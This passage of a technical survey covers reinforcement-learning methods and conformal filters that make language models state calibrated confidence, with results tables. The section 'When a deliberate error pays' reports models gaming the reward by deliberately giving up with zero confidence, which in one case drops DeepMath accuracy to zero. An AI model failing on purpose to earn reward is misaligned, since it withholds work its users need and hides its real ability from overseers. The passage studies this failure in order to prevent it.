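The model got only 12% of SimpleQA right, so its ECE of 0.34 there must come mostly from overconfidence, while it got 91% of CommonsenseQA right, so its error there must come mostly from underconfidence. Lowering every confidence figure would therefore improve calibration on SimpleQA and worsen it on CommonsenseQA. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset and this one was easy.

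The HotpotQA ECE of 0.03 was the lowest among the models tested. With the same training data, RLCR lowered the HotpotQA ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. When Damani and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for correctness-only training.

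### When a deliberate error pays

The guarantee against deliberate errors depends on how heavily the reward weighs the Brier penalty. With weight $k$, an honest model's expected reward is

$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

For $k = 2$ and $p = 0.3$ this is −0.12, so a model does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0, which gets a reward of 0. For $k = 1$ the honest attempt gets 0.09, so the model does better to try. The table also includes a reward that subtracts the logarithmic penalty instead.

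| Chance of being right | Brier, $k=1$ (RLCR) | Brier, $k=2$ | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Giving up yields a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being right is below 50% with $k = 2$, or below about 65% with the logarithmic penalty.

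Damani and colleagues produced this failure in an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could also write the invalid answer −1 with confidence 0. Under the logarithmic reward it wrote −1 nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. Under the Brier reward it kept predicting and got 34% right. On HotpotQA, however, a model trained with the logarithmic reward behaved normally, with 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07.

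The failure occurs on ordinary questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a range of rewards and broke down its accuracy by question difficulty. HotpotQA-Modified is their version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, and BigMath and DeepMath are sets of math problems.

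| Questions | Correctness only | Brier, $k=1$ | Brier, $k=2$ | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
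| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the Brier weight reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the calculation, since hard questions are the ones where giving up earns more reward. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Some users might welcome that reply when the model would probably get the question wrong.

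The mathematics results fit less well. On DeepMath, the model gave up on almost every problem, although some of the easy ones must have been worth attempting even at $k = 2$. On BigMath, it rarely gave up, even though it solved only a third of the hard problems. Tan and colleagues do not establish when a model will learn to give up, so a flawed reward that appears to work on one dataset can still severely reduce accuracy on another.

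Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $c$, $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one, and $p$ the true probability that the answer is right. They require that $f$ rise and $g$ fall as confidence rises, that the expected reward be highest when the model states $p$ as its confidence, and that this expected reward, $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, rise with $p$. If the second requirement holds, the slope of this expression is $f(p) - g(p)$. So a model gains nothing by failing on purpose as long as a right answer never gets a smaller reward than a wrong one given with the same confidence.

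The gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer is smallest at zero confidence, so that is the only place to check. With weight $k$ on the Brier penalty, the gap there is $1-k$, so the largest safe weight is 1. No weight makes the logarithmic penalty safe, because the penalty on a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Setting a minimum confidence solves this. With a weight of about 0.19, the logarithmic reward is safe down to a confidence of 1/203, and Tan and colleagues saw no gaming when they used this reward.

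These conditions also connect RLCR to the threshold penalties of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a model states its confidence, an examiner then draws a threshold $t$ at random, and the answer counts only if the confidence exceeds $t$. Tan and colleagues prove that the average score is a safe reward for any continuous distribution of thresholds. If the distribution has density $2(1-t)$, which makes low thresholds more likely, the average score equals the RLCR reward.

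A reward can meet every condition and still train a model badly. Tan and colleagues' Brier-log hybrid gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence. It creates no incentive to fail, yet training with it gave 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% for correctness-only training. Rewards that create no incentive to fail also differ in how they penalize small errors in confidence. The hybrid penalizes overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, while other rewards do the reverse, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction their reward penalized less.

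### Training the confidence separately from the answer

A model cannot learn to game the confidence reward by changing its answers if that reward does not affect how it answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first and treats that answer as fixed. The model then states its confidence from 0 to 10, and a clipped logarithmic score rewards only the tokens of that number.

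They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. Its ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, had about the same ECE (0.02) but a lower AUROC (0.82). On the medical exam questions of MedQA, which neither was trained on, the trained model's ECE was 0.11 and the probe's was 0.21, compared with 0.45 for the model before training. On CommonsenseQA, training raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.64 but left the ECE at about 0.29. The ECE after training on TriviaQA also varied by model: 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.09 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.15 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

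Holding the answer fixed during training means that the model doesn't learn to answer better. DCPO, described in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), trains the model to answer and to state its confidence at the same time, but scores the two separately. The reasoning tokens receive the plain correctness reward, and the confidence tokens receive a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines the correctness of this answer with the share of the model's attempts at the question that are correct.

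The mixed target reduces the influence of luck, but Tan and colleagues note that the reward is not proper. Suppose a model solves a question in 60% of its attempts and cannot tell its good attempts from its bad ones. With an equal mix, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The average absolute difference from the target is smallest at the median target, which is 0.8, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating 0.8, although its true chance of being right is 0.6.

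In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using only the share of correct attempts as the target. All attempts at a question then have the same target, so the model learns how hard the question is for it but isn't rewarded for spotting which attempt failed. This suits their purpose of letting a 7-billion-parameter model pass hard questions to a 32-billion-parameter model.

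They set the hand-off threshold at the large model's accuracy, 69% on 500 mathematics problems. After correctness-only training, the small model was so confident that it handed only 1% of the problems to the large model, and the pair solved 57.6%. With the new reward, it handed over 60%, and the pair solved 67.5% at 7% less cost than using the large model for everything. With the Brier reward, it handed over 72.5%, and the pair solved 66.3% but cost slightly more than the large model alone. On three less familiar sets of mathematics problems, the new reward saved 21.5% of the cost and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

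### Habitual confidence values

All these methods reward the confidence a model states, so they can only reinforce values it sometimes states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that this range can be narrow. Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B answered each problem in a large mathematics set ten times. Before any confidence training, each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses and gave wrong answers the same few high values as right ones.

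Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward or away from a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time, nearly always states 0.95, and states 0.3 once in a thousand responses. If training samples responses in groups of 32, only about 3% of groups contain a 0.3, and training cannot reward it in the rest. The model instead learns to shift between the values it already states often, which can bring its average confidence in line with its accuracy without giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

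This happened when RLCR trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not improve, and the number of different confidence values per question stayed low. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The same behavior may explain why RLCR helped Qwen3-8B less than Qwen2.5-7B in the experiments of Damani and colleagues, where the Qwen2.5 model came to use the full range from 0 to 1.

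The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness, scored 1 or 0. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for correct responses and 0.3 for incorrect ones. The fine-tuning data contain the same number of responses for each target value. The model learns to state the target confidence from all of these responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

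The paper compares several methods on Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics and tested on eight mathematical and eight general sets:

| Training | Math accuracy | Math ECE | General accuracy | General ECE | Math ECE with CalibSFT | General ECE with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.3% | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.52 | – | – |
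| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.17 | 43.7% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.12 | 44.0% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

No confidence reward is best on both mathematics and general questions. DCPO has the lowest ECE on mathematics and the highest of the three on general questions, while Rewarding Doubt shows the opposite pattern. Starting from CalibSFT helped all three, and on general questions it made more difference than the choice of reward. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning, shown in the first row, lowered the general ECE from 0.47 to 0.25. But it also lowered the AUROC there from 0.66 to 0.61, so confidence matched accuracy better on average but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. RLCR after CalibSFT reached an AUROC of 0.71.

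### Reading the confidence from the model's probabilities

Sampling makes rare confidence values hard to learn, so some methods directly train the probabilities a model assigns to those values. *ConfTuner* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward with a supervised loss, a version of the Brier score for the tokens that express confidence. Li, Xiong and colleagues prove that this loss is a proper scoring rule, and it needs no prior estimate of what the confidence should be. They report better calibration on several reasoning tasks, and better results when a model uses its confidence to decide which answers to correct or pass to another model. They also extend the method to GPT-4o, whose weights are not public.

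Fan and colleagues go further and do without a written number. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, which can be called "high" and "low". When the model reaches the place for its confidence, the software reads the probability of each and calculates

$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}.$$

If the two probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, the confidence is 0.75. This readout can take any value between 0 and 1, and the same response always gives the same value. It is also differentiable, so the training program can calculate exactly how a small change in each of the model's weights would change it. The program can therefore move the confidence toward its target even if the model has never stated a confidence near it.

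Written numbers lack this flexibility. In Fan and colleagues' tests, models trained with correctness-only rewards, RLCR or DCPO used the equivalent of fewer than ten equally common confidence values. Many right answers therefore had the same confidence as wrong ones, which lowers the AUROC whatever the values are. CREDO also uses the readout to improve accuracy, by giving more weight in training to answers whose outcome was surprising. Fan and colleagues report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared on mathematics and programming.

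CREDO uses DCPO's mixed target but replaces the absolute difference with a squared one. This removes the incentive to exaggerate in the earlier example, because the best figure is now the average target, 0.6. But Fan and colleagues prove that the mixed target still shifts the ideal readout toward the question's average success rate, so a model that could recognize its right answers perfectly would learn to give them less than full confidence. The readout also requires access to the model's token probabilities.

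### A second confidence for the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and a reward that checks only the answer would then teach it to be confident. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for its confidence $c_a$ in the answer and its confidence $c_r$ in the reasoning as a whole. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a multiple of $(c_a - c_r)^2$ when the answer is right, or a multiple of $c_r^2$ when it is wrong. The training does not check whether the reasoning is correct.

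They trained three models on mathematics problems. On six unfamiliar sets, RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR for all three:

| Model | RLCR accuracy | RL-ARC accuracy | RLCR ECE | RL-ARC ECE | RLCR AUROC | RL-ARC AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 47.3% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.0% | 51.6% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 42.1% | 43.3% | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

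For two of the three models the AUROC did not change, so the second figure did not help to pick out wrong answers. The reward itself suggests another source of the gain. If both multiples equal $\lambda$, the best reasoning confidence to state is $p\,c_a$. Substituting that into the expected reward gives a best answer confidence of

$$c_a = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)},$$

which is lower than $p$ unless the answer is certain to be right or wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, a model with an even chance of being right should state 0.4. The reward is thus no longer proper, and it favors underconfidence. That can reduce the ECE of an overconfident model without giving it any better knowledge of its errors.

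An ablation also raises doubts about what the reasoning confidence contributes. Lee and Lee removed one part of the reward at a time. With only the penalty on wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.15, slightly better than with both parts. But a model can avoid that penalty entirely by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning, which would make the stated confidence useless to a reader. With only the part for right answers, the ECE was 0.21, about the same as RLCR's. Lee and Lee report that RL-ARC also made the reasoning confidence more accurate, but they used another language model to judge the reasoning and acknowledge that its judgments contain errors.

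Their comparison includes a method that combines confidence figures stated throughout the reasoning. On the unfamiliar questions, this method had an ECE of 0.22 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.31 with Qwen3-8B, both worse than RLCR.

### What the written analysis adds

Unlike a separate classifier, RLCR also produces an analysis that a reader can examine. To measure how much the analysis improves the stated confidence, Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip it. The ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on unfamiliar questions. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on unfamiliar questions, so most of the improvement comes from the reward. The analysis may contribute even less than the first test suggests, because the model had never answered without one during training. A model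 trained from the start without an analysis would be a fairer comparison.

Damani and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, some on responses from the correctness-only model and others on RLCR responses with the confidence figure removed but the analysis kept. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers given the analysis did better. At 7 billion, the two kinds did about equally well. The analysis apparently makes errors easier to detect, but a large enough classifier can detect them from the solution alone.

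On familiar questions, a classifier performs about as well as RLCR. Its ECE was 0.07 against RLCR's 0.03 on HotpotQA, and both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, where the classifier separated right from wrong answers better (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR did better on unfamiliar questions, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58 after training on HotpotQA, and it needs only one model. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons it generalizes better: the written analysis may help, the confidence can draw on the same internal activity that produced the answer, and the confidence must keep adapting during training as the model improves. Their experiments do not separate these explanations. Rewarding Doubt, whose confidence training rewards only the number, also transferred better than a probe.

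Better analyses can make the model's stated confidence more accurate. RLCR's analyses for mathematics were often generic, so Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, matching the classifier, and the ECE on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.25 to 0.18. But accuracy on the unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

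An analysis can also give a poor reason for an appropriate amount of doubt. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name with a confidence of 0.25, while the correctness-only model gave a different wrong name with full confidence. The RLCR analysis included the sensible point that the name was not well known in the field. It also included a claim that the awarding society's website has no information on the winner, although the model had not looked at any website.

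In another example, five friends watch 91 films between them, counting repeats, and the question is how many different films they saw. All five watched 5 of the films together, three of them shared another 3, and the remaining two shared another 2. The right answer is $91 - 20 - 6 - 2 = 63$. The RLCR model subtracted only the 20 repeats from the films that everyone saw, and answered 71 with a confidence of 0.6. Its analysis described the approach as reasonable and attributed the remaining doubt to an ambiguous phrase in the question. A reader who followed that analysis would have reread the question and missed the two omitted subtractions.

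## Confidence in long answers, multiple answers and unfamiliar questions

The rewards described so far need a short answer that a program can mark right or wrong, but many useful answers are longer. A biography may contain thirty claims, most of them true, and a reader can't tell from one confidence figure for the whole text which claims to check. If ten claims each have a 95% chance of being true and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Other questions have several reasonable answers, or none that anyone can verify.

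### Splitting a text into claims

Most methods for long text break it into short statements and score each one. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical pipeline. A language model extracts claims of at most 15 words and replaces pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense alone. A second model, sometimes with a web search, judges each claim. The software turns each judgment into a number between 0 and 1, then adjusts these numbers to fit accuracy on past examples. The user can use a claim's calibrated score, such as 0.85, to decide whether to accept it, look for evidence or ask an expert. A single score for the whole response would average over sentences that may differ widely in reliability.

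Claims can be extracted from long answers with few errors. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 extracted claims. One misstated the original text, 13 made no sense without their context, and the extractor missed three other claims. The system in *VeriFastScore* (2025), which both extracts and checks claims, did worse. The paper's first author reviewed 401 claims from 21 test cases and found omissions in about 29% of the cases. Of the errors counted in that review, 76% were claims the system wrongly marked as supported.

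Errors in that direction hurt calibration, because confidence fitted to lenient labels will be too high. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) traces some of them to compound claims accepted on partial evidence, and others to outdated evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) finds that splitting claims improves checking when each part has its own evidence and a reliable label, but can make no difference or make it worse when the labels are noisy.

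### A confidence figure after every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, avoid the extraction step. They train a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence as it goes along. During training, a fact-checking model compares each sentence with reference material and grades it from 0 to 10. With the grade $f$ and the confidence $c$ both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward rises with the average over sentences of

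$$f \ln c + (1-f)\ln(1-c),$$

which is highest at $c = f$. This part of the reward does not punish a false sentence as such, only a false sentence with high confidence. A model could exploit that by writing only trivial sentences, so the full reward also covers informativeness. Zhang and colleagues report that length and factual accuracy held up.

They trained Llama 3 8B on WildHallu, a set of topics taken from real chatbot conversations, and also tested it on Bios, a set of biographies. They used two training methods, GRPO and DPO. GRPO, which RLCR also uses, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares responses within a group. DPO learns from pairs of responses. Here, both responses in a pair contained the same sentences, but one had the fact-checker's grades and the other had random scores. LUQ, the main method they compared against, samples several responses and measures how well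 they agree. The calibration error in the table is a version of ECE for graded labels, and the rank correlation shows whether better sentences get higher confidence.

| Method | WildHallu Brier | WildHallu calibration error | WildHallu rank correlation | Bios Brier | Bios calibration error | Bios rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked directly | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
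| LUQ | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

The untrained model looks well calibrated on WildHallu, but its confidence has almost no relation to which sentences are true. It probably gave nearly every sentence a similar score, which happened to suit WildHallu but not Bios. LoVeC did well on all three measures, and in a speed test it was about 20 times faster than LUQ because it writes each answer only once.

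A LoVeC score is harder to interpret than a probability, though. If half of a sentence is true, the fact-checker may grade it 5, so a confidence of 5 can mean either an even chance that the sentence is true or near certainty that it is half true.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that GRPO gives a weak signal for long text because it compares whole responses that make different claims. Differences in reward then mostly reflect what the model wrote rather than how well it judged its own claims. The paper proposes using DPO on pairs of responses that make the same claims and differ only in confidence. LoVeC's results give this some support, since DPO had lower calibration error than GRPO when models wrote their own text. But GRPO did better on both datasets in the table when the models were given fixed text to score.

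### Hedges that match the model's own consistency

People rarely read a column of scores, and phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not certain" fit more naturally into prose. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), from Yale and Google Research, describes a method called RLMF that trains models to hedge in proportion to their own uncertainty. The model samples several responses. The main target is for the confidence it states for a sentence to match how consistently the other samples agree with that sentence, rather than whether the sentence is true.

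The method adds a second layer of self-assessment. Let $F$ be the share of sentences in a response whose stated confidence is close enough to the measured consistency. The model also predicts this share, and the accuracy of its prediction $\hat F$ is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2.$$

When a response's predictions match consistency better than the group average, training multiplies the consistency part of its learning signal by $1+Z$. If the true share is 0.8, a prediction of 0.8 doubles that part, and a prediction of 0.3 multiplies it by 1.75. Correctness and ordinary calibration make up smaller parts of the reward. After training, a separate language model rewrites the text, replacing each score with a suitable hedge.

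On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between stated confidence and consistency, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 across ten datasets and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Rewriting the scores as hedges changed these results by at most 0.02. GPT-5 reached 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed for the task. Without the factor $1+Z$, Llama still reached 0.77, but Qwen fell to 0.51, below its starting score.

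Matching a model's hedging to its consistency across samples is a limited goal, because a model that repeats the same misconception in every sample should, by this standard, state it without a hedge. After RLMF, Llama expressed its uncertainty more faithfully than GPT-5 did, but it answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for GPT-5.

### Several answers with a probability each

A doctor who sees a patient with fever and a bloody cough wants a list of possible causes, not only the most likely one. Training only for correctness discourages such lists, because it teaches a model to repeat its single best answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to lists of answers. The model reasons once and then writes $K$ different answers, each with a confidence. Its reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty.

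Honest confidence earns the most, as in RLCR. An answer with probability $p_i$ of being right then adds

$$p_i - \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K}$$

to the expected reward. This grows with $p_i$, so the best policy is to list the $K$ likeliest answers.

In one example, the model assigned probabilities of 0.40 to tuberculosis, 0.30 to pneumonia and 0.30 to bronchitis. If exactly one diagnosis can be right, the chance that the list contains it is the sum of these probabilities, which is 1. If several can be right at once and they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.7$, or about 0.71.

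Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on DDXPlus, a set of patient descriptions, each with a list of plausible diagnoses. The model's lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. The lists also used little more than a third as many tokens. Adding the Brier penalty cut the ECE for whole lists from 0.13 to 0.02. The trade-off was a less accurate first choice, which was right 43% of the time instead of 55%.

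The method failed on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed. Each question has one right answer, and the model's three guesses included it less than 30% of the time, so the three confidence figures should usually have added up to far less than 1. They added up to about 1 instead, and training did not correct this. The ECE for whole lists was 0.44, and the first answer was also worse calibrated than under ordinary RLCR (0.31 against 0.13).

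### A filter with a guaranteed success rate

Training can improve confidence figures, but it gives no guarantees about them. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that leaves the model unchanged and uses past examples to control how often its output is wrong. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses it to delete doubtful claims.

Suppose a developer has 100 questions with a model's answers, and people have labelled every claim in them true or false. Each claim also has a score, such as how often it recurs when the model answers again. For each answer, the software finds the lowest cutoff that leaves only true claims. An answer whose highest-scoring false claim has 0.7 needs a cutoff just above 0.7. The software ranks the 100 cutoffs from lowest to highest and, for a target of 90%, picks the one at rank

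$$\lceil (100+1) \times 0.9 \rceil = 91.$$

From then on it deletes every claim that scores below this cutoff.

If a new question comes from the same source as the 100, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 101 positions among the cutoffs for those 100. The chance that it falls at or below the 91st is 91/101, or 90.1%, and in that case every claim left in the answer is true. This guarantee holds for any model and any scores, even random ones, though with random scores the filter would have to delete far more claims.

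Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets. Only about a quarter of its biographies were free of errors. Filtering out around half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On mathematics problems, deleting about 10% of the steps raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. But later steps may rely on a deleted step. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it depends on, which requires a map of those dependencies. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the true map may not be available in practice.

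Stricter targets can remove most claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered answers that two small models had written after several rounds of document search. Without the filter, 56% to 76% of answers contained only supported claims, depending on the model and dataset. With a 95% target, the filter raised this to 96% to 97%, but it kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty.

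An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claim. In the worst case, only 9.7% of answers still had any content. At least 2.8% of all answers contained an unsupported claim, which is more than a quarter of those with content. A reader who saw only the answers with content would therefore be wrong to expect 95% of them to be sound.

Calibrating on few examples made the filter stricter. Rehman and Yeh used 30 questions at a time. For a 95% target, the formula selects the 30th and strictest of the 30 cutoffs, so a single bad answer determined the cutoff for all the others. For a 97% target, the formula would need a 31st cutoff, which doesn't exist, so the filter would have to delete everything.

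Better scores reduce the loss of claims. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39% on medical questions with a 90% target by learning how to combine four scores. The paper also lets the target vary. In GPT-3.5's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly everything, while a 63% target kept nearly everything. Most readers would probably find the fuller answer more useful, even with the lower target. The method picks a target that should preserve at least 70% of the claims and reports it with the answer. The reported targets mostly ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the filtered answers were free of errors.

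### When the guarantee fails

The 90% is an average over many questions and over the possible sets of calibration examples. With 100 examples, the success rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The guarantee also depends on the labels, because the filter will accept false claims if the fact-checker does.

The guarantee depends most on new questions resembling those used for calibration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to text from a smaller model. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration examples brought the share back to the target but left many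 more answers empty. Like RLCR's trained confidence, a guarantee for familiar questions therefore doesn't reliably carry over to unfamiliar ones.

Even with no change in the questions, an average can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model writes 0.8 beside each of 1,000 answers about people:

| Subject | Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known people | 500 | 0.8 | 450 (90%) | 0.1 too low |
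| Obscure people | 500 | 0.8 | 350 (70%) | 0.1 too high |
| All | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 (80%) | none |

The ECE is zero, but a local historian who asks only about obscure people will find that 30% of the answers are wrong, although the model's confidence figures imply 20%.

Cherian and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3.5's biographies. With an ordinary conformal filter, the success rate varied with how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. They replaced the single cutoff with one that depends on the subject's group, and the success rate came close to the target in every group. The new filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. Multicalibration, a related goal, requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many possibly overlapping groups.

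A developer must choose the groups in advance, and each group needs enough examples. The least-viewed pages made up 1.5% of the data, or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration biographies. Making the groups ever smaller doesn't remove the need to choose, because without strong assumptions about the data, a filter can give an exact guarantee for every individual question only by returning nothing useful.

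### Easy questions asked many times

Confidence also has to remain reliable when someone repeats or rewords a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

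The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers estimated that these models would get 16 tries in a row right, four on each question in a family, 86% of the time on average. These figures don't estimate error rates in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development.

If each try had an independent 3% chance of error, only 61% of families would have no errors in 16 tries. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeated sampling would reveal the occasional errors, but not the constant ones if the model gave the same wrong answer each time.

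Failing one question was also only a weak sign that a model would fail its variants. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three variants together had only 11 failures. Consulting a second model would rarely have helped with that variant.

Some models also seldom signal doubt when they are wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers, so Anthropic's models may simply hedge more often in general.

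### Questions without an answer key

Every method here needs a way to judge whether an answer is correct, and for many questions there isn't one. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, annotators labeled claims as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. The researchers counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as errors. Another team could reasonably do the reverse, and the same filter would then keep different text and have a different success rate. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating every statement as checkable can unfairly penalize a model for its examples and hypotheticals.

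Software also has trouble telling which claims are checkable. *ContextClaim* (2026) examines models that use Wikipedia to help decide. Among the statements they wrongly classed as checkable, 27% were opinions or calls to action that mentioned real people or organizations. One was a tweet that praised a president's "bold move" on vaccine mandates and predicted that it would "save countless lives". The praise is a value judgment. The prediction concerns a real quantity, but checking it would require estimating how many people would have died without the mandates, which experts could dispute for years.

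Several substitutes for an answer key are available, but each tests something other than whether the answer is correct. RLMF uses the model's own consistency, which can be measured for any question but shows only how settled the model's answer is. Coherence tests such as BASIL also work without an answer key, but they don't test for truth. A model could also learn from expert labels to predict, for example, that 70% of a panel would agree with a claim. That figure can be well calibrated as a forecast of expert opinion even if the experts are wrong. The Scientist AI proposal records who made a contested claim, which is usually easier to verify than the claim itself.

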